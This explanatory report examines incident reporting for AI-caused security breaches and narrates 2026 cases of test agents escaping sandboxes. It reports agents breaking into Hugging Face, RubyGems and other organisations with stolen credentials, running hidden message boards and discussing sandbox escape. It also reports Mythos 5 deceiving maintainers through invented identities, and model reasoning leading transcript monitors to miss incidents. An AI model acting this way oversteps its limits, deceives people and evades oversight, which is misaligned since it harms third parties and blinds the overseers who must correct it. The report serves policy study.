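# AI-Caused Security Breaches: Calls for a Federal Investigation and the Design of Incident Reporting

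## What incident reporting is and why AI intrusions strain it

Incident reporting is the practice of notifying a public authority, usually under a legal duty and by a deadline, that something has gone wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries that rely on it, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. When the paper was written, in July 2025, only China and the European Union had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

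In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three other organisations. Neither company had meant its models to access anyone's real systems. Advocates called on Congress to intervene, and lawyers examined which reporting laws applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the break-in.

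### Models, agents and the tests they undergo

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several laws instead define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. An internal-only model is one that the developer uses or tests but has not released. Arnold and Llerena expect that, most of the time, these models will be more capable than any available to the public.

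An agent is an AI model with tools and permission to take many steps on its own towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) mentions creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents. A chatbot's mistake may be confined to a single question and answer, but an incident with an agent runs through a long series of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out. This matters for reporting because explaining why an incident happened requires a record of the whole series.

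Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems and the internet. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because an agent without tools can't do much worth testing. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes containers that gave agents a command line, the Python programming language and a way to install software packages. The packages came through an internal server so that containers didn't have to contact the public internet directly, but this server was also a possible way out of the sandbox.

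A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at full effort. Capture-the-flag challenges are a common form for hacking. The tester hides secret text, the flag, on another machine, gives the model a fictional story about the target, and leaves it to find its own way in. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges. OpenAI used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

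Both companies ran these tests with some safeguards off. A released model usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests such as "break into this server". With the classifiers on, the test would mostly measure the classifiers. Developers want to measure what the model can do without them, partly to decide how strong the safeguards need to be before release, and Anthropic calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The companies differed in which safeguards they turned off. Anthropic removed only the classifiers and monitoring, and its models kept their safety training. OpenAI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

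The reasoning behind the practice is sound within limits, but the practice relies on the sandbox for nearly all protection when the model is least restricted and has instructions to hack something. Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only if the containment holds.

### Notice, report, disclosure and investigation

People who said in the summer of 2026 that the AI companies should have "reported" the break-ins could have meant any of four things: notice to the victim, a report to a regulator, disclosure to the public, or investigation. The confusion is older than these cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, complains in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that people use those three terms interchangeably and end up with rules that suit none of them. The four-part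 division used here differs slightly from the Forum's because it is more useful for intrusions into other people's systems.

Notifying the victim is the most urgent. An organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, fix the weakness the intruder used and find out what was taken, but these steps help less a week later. It may also have customers to warn. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its three cases, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

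A report to a regulator is a formal, one-way notification from a company to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred. Authorities want these reports for different reasons. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells organisations that reporting speeds up the response to live threats, lets the agency warn other potential victims, and brings the reporting organisation federal technical help. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the aims of the European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents as early warning, accountability, corrective measures and transparency. For frontier AI, Arnold and Llerena emphasise learning, because developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and incident reports narrow that gap.

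Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. If a regulator fines companies for mistakes they report voluntarily, companies stop reporting them.

Proposals also differ on how serious an event must be to warrant a report. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. An example would be a model that gets out of its sandbox but touches nobody's systems. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to hear about the most worrying events, such as loss of control over a model, even when no harm follows. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, because broad mandatory triggers could bury the serious reports and make companies less candid. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have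 an interest in narrower requirements, but the concern about burying serious reports is reasonable.

A regulator may keep a report confidential. California exempts its AI incident reports from the state's public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary. So a company can comply with the law without the public learning anything about the particular incident.

Public disclosure is a separate step, and in these cases it was voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on its website on 21 July and updated it as the work went on. Publication lets customers judge their own exposure and lets outside specialists check the company's account. Arnold and Llerena credit researchers on blogs and social media with many of the best early questions, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the prompts had asked for, and whether there had been earlier signs. But the company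 chooses what to publish and has no obligation to answer questions raised on blogs.

Investigation fills that gap, at least when the investigator can compel answers. It is a separate power from receiving reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to investigate their own incidents but doesn't specifically require them to report the results. It adds that authorities have separate and extensive powers to investigate. Arnold and Llerena say such powers are useful in practice because officials often can't know which details they need until after an incident, so no reporting form will ask for all of them in advance.

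A review commissioned by the company only partly meets the need for an independent investigation. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its models' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the consumer group Public Citizen wanted above all to know what happened after Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI says it detected the intrusion on 19 July, so the review doesn't cover most of that period. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and covers transcripts from beyond the time of the incidents as well as conversations with staff. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, whereas a public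 investigator with legal powers would not need that consent.

### What counts as a model-driven intrusion

A model-driven intrusion is unauthorised access to another party's systems by an AI model that no person told to break into them. For example, a model told to break into a fictional target in a capture-the-flag test may end up in a real company's systems. "Intrusion" fits such events better than "cyberattack" because it doesn't imply a motive. Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access, and a model looking for the answer to a test may have no malice towards the company.

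People confuse three other kinds of event with this one. The most familiar is a criminal using an AI tool. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million financial scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out. In that case, a person chose the victim and wanted the money, and the AI made the job easier. Developers have some experience with these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes finding people who tried to use its models maliciously, cutting off their access, and passing intelligence to the authorities where appropriate.

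In an attack on an AI company, by contrast, the AI is the target. An outsider might secretly alter a company's model to change its answers. Thomson Reuters (2026) warns that such tampering leaves no clean log entry, only small statistical changes that look much like normal drift. Although Hugging Face is an AI company, the July case counts as a model-driven intrusion because of where the intruder came from.

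Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds, can also be stolen. Someone who copies them effectively has the model. A thief could take the files from a server, or could send the model thousands of queries and reconstruct its weights from the answers, a method that Thomson Reuters also discusses. In either case, the model is the stolen property. A model that copied its own weights to an outside machine would also be carrying out the theft, but Anthropic says that none of its models did so in the three cases it described.

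Model-driven intrusions also involve both safety and security, which specialists treat as separate kinds of incident. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that safety work protects outsiders from an AI system, while security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting is therefore designed for incidents with a clear attacker and a clear victim, where the victim runs the system that failed. A model-driven intrusion combines a safety failure at the developer with a security breach at another company, and the two may look unrelated until someone connects them. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote their proposals for agents that an attacker has compromised, and they mention the OpenAI and Anthropic cases only as ones to which part of the scheme could apply.

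### Victim-side and source-side reporting

Most cyber reporting rules are victim-side, meaning they place the duty to report on the organisation that someone broke into. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, as codified in the U.S. Code, gives a covered entity (an organisation to which the law applies) 72 hours to report when it "experiences a covered cyber incident". The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) also describe the incident as one "experienced by a covered entity". Europe's two main regimes, as described by HSF Kramer, take much the same approach. The General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, while the NIS2 directive on network security calls for an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within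 72 hours and a final report within a month.

This makes sense for ordinary crime, because the victim knows which machines were affected and whose data was on them, and criminals don't report themselves. The absence of a human attacker also changes little for the victim. HSF Kramer observes that the European definition of a data breach depends on the failure of security and its consequences and expressly covers accidents, so the victim's duties stay the same.

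The victim of an AI intrusion may not know the facts that an incident report most needs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion but still could not identify the model behind them. Even the best possible report from Hugging Face would have lacked the model's name, the task it was pursuing, the safeguards its developer had switched off and the way it got out. OpenAI had those facts in its records, along with warning signs from the weeks before. A government would most want these facts because they bear on whether the same thing could happen again elsewhere. Anthropic's cases show a worse gap, because a victim that has not noticed a break-in will not report it.

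This is an argument for source-side reporting, which places the duty to report on the organisation whose model or test produced the intrusion. Unlike a typical criminal intruder, that organisation is an identifiable company with logs, lawyers and a way to contact the regulator. But it would be reporting its own failure, which few companies like to do, and it can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic found its cases in late July by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, and the earliest case dated from April. If the reporting deadline ran from discovery, a source-side rule would have done little in those months unless it also required developers to look for intrusions.

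The developer also sees only part of what happened. It can read what its model did, but it may not know whose records were in the database the model opened. Wei and Heim argue for collecting reports from several parties when knowledge is spread out like this. In their example, the American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of the reports but added information to another 7 per cent that others had already filed.

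AI intrusions do not always originate with the developer. Anthropic's three cases arose in or around a test environment that belonged to an outside evaluation firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running the test and had deliberately given the model internet access. A reporting duty that applied only to developers might miss the organisation with the best records.

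Some laws already place reporting duties on developers and manufacturers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. HSF Kramer calls this distinctive because the duty applies to the model's maker as well as the organisation that suffered the harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a looser precedent. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give early warning, within 24 hours, of flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the law firm CMS's *AI in every product*. That duty concerns flaws in a manufacturer's own products, which differs from the case of an AI model that finds flaws in other people's products. California, New York and Illinois also impose a reporting duty on frontier developers, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once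 fought*, none of the summer's breakouts triggered California's.

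## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts of the July intrusion, which show fairly exactly who knew what on which day, and whom they told. Most of the evidence about events inside OpenAI comes from its technical report of 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and chose what to publish. The main dates are as follows.

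| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and use strangers' Hugging Face accounts | An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security alert inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI tells the maker of the server's software about a flaw |
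| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them; OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Hugging Face has told law enforcement, but doesn't know whose model it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Security alert about OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
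| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public learns whose models they were |

### Warning signs from April to early July

The trouble started on an internal OpenAI server that ran JFrog's Artifactory and supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI later established that agents first wrote a file of their own to it on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added more, until the server held a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

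Agents also used other people's accounts that month. On 13 May, one searched Hugging Face for the missing file with an access token that a user had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens, created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there to relay web traffic. This happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July break-in. It looks like a separate, minor model-driven intrusion, because the agents used strangers' accounts without being told to. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention the accounts in its description of what the team saw.

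On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the package server, a shared machine that was never part of the test. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, probably because a hacking test can be expected to set off hacking alarms.

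The agents kept their access for another week, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity brought the server down. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

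Early press coverage made this response sound more deliberate than it was. Fortune (2026), covering OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, wrote that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not realise that the board existed or how significant it was, even though one team had seen signs of it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June. A reporting duty that begins when "the company" becomes aware of something would have to specify whose awareness counts.

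OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published on its website the same day says they "should have".

### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

The rebuilt server kept the agents off the public internet for about two days. They reached it again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They were looking for answers to their test, ExploitGym. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

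The agents reached Hugging Face through other people's systems. On 9 July they took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

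According to OpenAI, by 13 July agents had run code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and had downloaded four private code repositories. They had collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to third-party services. In one private repository they altered code and opened a draft request to adopt the change, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live product.

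Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 27 July. The summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. The true total may be higher, because the count covers only the actions that investigators could recover, mostly from logs the agents had left on the machine they used as a base. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of the actions on 11 July.

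The figure sounds more alarming than it should, because most of the actions achieved nothing. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses. In Hugging Face's view, the difference was volume. The agents tried so many paths that the few successful ones were hard to pick out, and reconstructing the events by hand was impractical.

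The two companies have disagreed about what data the agents reached. OpenAI's first statement said its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". The security vendor SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points out that Hugging Face's timeline corrects this: the agents failed to connect to the main production database but got into a smaller internal one. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face's version is probably more reliable, because the company was better placed to know which of its databases was which.

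Agents copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one on Hugging Face, and uploaded a private CyberGym archive in encrypted pieces to another public dataset. A data-protection regulator might treat these uploads differently from a case in which a model only read the files.

OpenAI had a written record of all this as it happened, because the models wrote out their reasoning before acting. One agent described the activity as an attack on a third party and added, "This is arguably unauthorized," but continued anyway. Others refused to join once they saw what was on the board. OpenAI had automated monitors that checked such reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

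### Which models were responsible

Two models took part in the intrusion. Agents running on one of them, an internal-only model that a small number of OpenAI staff used for research, carried out the main chain of events at Hugging Face, from the first access to the theft of credentials and private data. This model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's most capable released models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

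GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents running on it repeated one of the break-in methods on another Hugging Face worker, read protected data and did some of the copying into public datasets. In their outside review, METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

On 21 July, OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that it planned to offer the model to customers. On 28 July it corrected this, saying that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction complicates regulation, because a law that covers models only once they reach the market would not cover the one that did most of the damage.

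### How the companies found each other

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. It had told law enforcement and hired outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

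In its disclosure, Hugging Face correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but not where it came from. It suggested that someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It did not mention the possibility of a developer's own test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines.

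OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and it contacted the company on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At that point, OpenAI thought of itself as a possible victim.

After Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents turned back to OpenAI's research systems. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and this alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also created new internet connections that might have exposed part of the research network. Some of these agents ran on a different internal-only model and had found key material left behind by earlier agents.

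In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then rebuilt the cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

That same day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. It is also worrying, because each company held strong evidence and neither made the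 connection until OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

OpenAI said publicly the next day that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is accurate about the alert on OpenAI's own servers, but it omits how much the link to Hugging Face depended on Hugging Face's evidence.

Reuters soon published a less flattering account, which ran in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Citing people familiar with the investigation, it reported that OpenAI had failed to notice the hack for about a week, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" without specifying them. One may be the date of first contact, which Reuters put at around 20 July, whereas the technical report mentions the customer inquiry on 17 July. OpenAI's own dates support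 Reuters on the delay in noticing. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert of 19 July, and nine between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's.

On 23 July, within days of the public statement, a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the intrusion, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

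### Shutting down the models

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, but it took longer to shut down the models. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use. If a rule required a company to report the date of containment, the company could therefore honestly give several different dates, depending on whether containment refers to the test, the model or everything built from the model.

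OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

### Other organisations the agents reached

OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. They had used a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

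The victim in Modal's case is not obvious. Fortune (2026), following Reuters, reported that Modal had confirmed OpenAI's agent accessed its systems. Modal also says that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not compromised. The agents had taken over one customer's application, which was open to anyone, and gained administrator control inside it. They then used it to run commands against Hugging Face and connected it to Hugging Face's internal network. Modal's customer therefore had an intruder in its system and was also the apparent source of an attack on Hugging Face.

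OpenAI's report identifies another affected service only as "Organization 1". The agents used a login that one of its users had exposed, and from 9 to 13 July they kept stolen credentials and attack files in that user's account. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the misuse of the account. JFrog, whose software had the flaws, was not itself broken into. Every other company running that software had an interest in a quick fix, and OpenAI says it reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the repairs.

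The list of affected organisations grew in the autumn, when OpenAI widened its review from this incident to its models' activity across the internet. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Press reports named the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected. OpenAI generally does not name the organisations and lets them decide whether to come forward. It still describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case it has found.

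## Other intrusions by AI models in 2026 and how they came to light

OpenAI's statement of 21 July led other developers to check their records, and by October about a dozen more cases were public. Several had happened before the Hugging Face break-in. Developers found some of the cases in their logs, but journalists and volunteer researchers exposed others, including some that a company had known about for weeks and had not disclosed.

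### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It told the affected organisations and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. Public disclosure came a week after the review began, but the first incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had read the transcripts closely enough. Anthropic's July account also mentions notifying the team behind PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but does not mention notifying any public authority.

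Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The name of its fictional target happened to match a real company's web domain, and the model broke into that company in four runs. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its fuller assessment in September added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so a regulator relying on the July account would not have known about the deletion.

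Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a live database.

In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic at first saw this as reason for cautious optimism about newer models. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, and in most reruns it continued the attack.

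The first search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's staff found it in August while compiling transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer, and might not have found it so soon if METR had not asked for files. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion on 9 September, about eight months after it happened, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second scan by Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

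Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. In one particularly persuasive experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly read incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

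The same bias could keep an incident from being discovered. Anthropic tested one of the automated monitors it uses to review transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

### Meta, Google and a shared testing firm

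Irregular also ran tests for other developers. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, after the news site The Information reported it. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a security flaw in the other company's systems. The Information also reported that the model changed those systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Members of the US Senate seem to have learned of the case from the press, since the August letter (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026) cites a Reuters story as its first source.

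OpenAI published its own case involving Irregular at about the same time. An OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, the same coincidence that had misled Opus 4.7.

Google's cases took longer to become public. In May its Gemini model entered protected systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model ended each intrusion when it determined that the company was real. Willison writes that Google knew of all three intrusions in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it. Google explained the delay by saying that the model had stopped at once and done no harm.

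That is a reasonable argument against alarming the public, but a weak one for leaving the decision to Google, because the owner of a system can judge better than the intruder's developer whether an intrusion did harm. Also, no developer could have learned from its own logs that nine incidents at four developers, including four at Anthropic, happened in tests that Irregular had built or run.

### The UK government's test

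The UK AI Security Institute reported fastest, on 4 August, a week after the tests ended. From 25 to 28 July, it had run 122 attempts at two hacking challenges with the developers' cyber safeguards off and, unlike in the Irregular cases, with internet access deliberately on. It found 19 instances where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

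In the most serious instance, described in passages Willison quotes, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It created a second account to vouch for the change and emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, Mythos 5 denied it and used the second account to support the denial.

The institute describes the attempts as unsuccessful and knows of no real-world harm. However, the agent briefly had access to a sandbox where a suspicious outsider tried out the code. This was at most a minor intrusion, but the deception was worse than anything in Anthropic's four cases, where Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. In its assessment, Anthropic leaves the UK case for later.

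A government body had run this test, so the question of notifying the government did not arise. That body was also reporting on its own decision to give the agents internet access.

### RubyGems

The maintainers of RubyGems, the standard package service for the Ruby programming language, noticed the intruders almost immediately. They had already closed sign-ups when The Hacker News (2026) covered the "major malicious attack" in May. Nobody knew then who was behind it, and it took four months for the public to find out.

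OpenAI had asked the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, and they used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. They uploaded packages that caused a linked documentation site, RubyDoc.info, to run their code and fetch public documents from British government websites. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that they uploaded more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May alone. RubyGems closed registration for four days. After it reopened, agents published another 88 packages up to 18 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

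On 12 May agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not yet know about. The RubyGems team found no evidence that the attempt worked, though researchers who later studied it could not rule out that it had. RubyGems discovered the flaw only in July and then fixed it. If OpenAI had spotted the attempt in its records in May and told RubyGems, users would have been exposed for about two months less.

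The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, published its findings on 11 September. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. OpenAI had already acknowledged that agents on a German wiki were its own, and those agents had opened 49 of the same files. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said in a statement that the agents had carried out "benign tasks" (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*). The collective told Infosecurity Magazine that, as far as it knew from people in the RubyGems community, OpenAI had never informed them (*OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*).

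*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the lack of disclosure. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs two months after Hugging Face, or it knew about the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### The German wiki and what volunteers found next

OpenAI staff did know about the wiki case. Agents on a web research test turned DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, into a message board, though OpenAI had not meant them to write anything on the public internet. According to tbreak (2026), they first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, succeeded on 24 May and made more than 15,000 edits. The article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves over six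 weeks. The agents swapped test answers and discussed how to escape their restricted environment, attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

Whether this was an intrusion is debatable, because anyone could edit the site and the agents needed no stolen password to post. The main harm was that they posted thousands of unwanted messages on someone else's website. But the case clearly matters for safety, since in June the agents were sharing ways around OpenAI's restrictions, about a month before other agents broke into Hugging Face.

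Four researchers, three of whom later wrote the RubyGems report, worked out what had happened, and Reuters published the story in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared (Nolan, 2026). Whether EU law required OpenAI to report this case or the RubyGems one depends on how the AI Act defines a serious incident.

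Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers found more places where agents gathered within hours of the Reuters story. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits. Agents' requests had left one person's access key in a publicly readable log on a Vanderbilt University statistics page. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and in October confirmed edits by OpenAI agents, hundreds of thousands of data queries and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

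The volunteers could find these cases because the agents had written in public. If an agent logs in with someone's exposed password and reads without writing anything, the only traces are in the site's private logs and the developer's transcripts, which outsiders can't see. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent intrusions in which the agent wrote something publicly.

### The Australian health portal

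The notification of the June breach of an Australian government site is the best documented, because almost 100 pages of emails and text messages were presented to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's controls, read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server.

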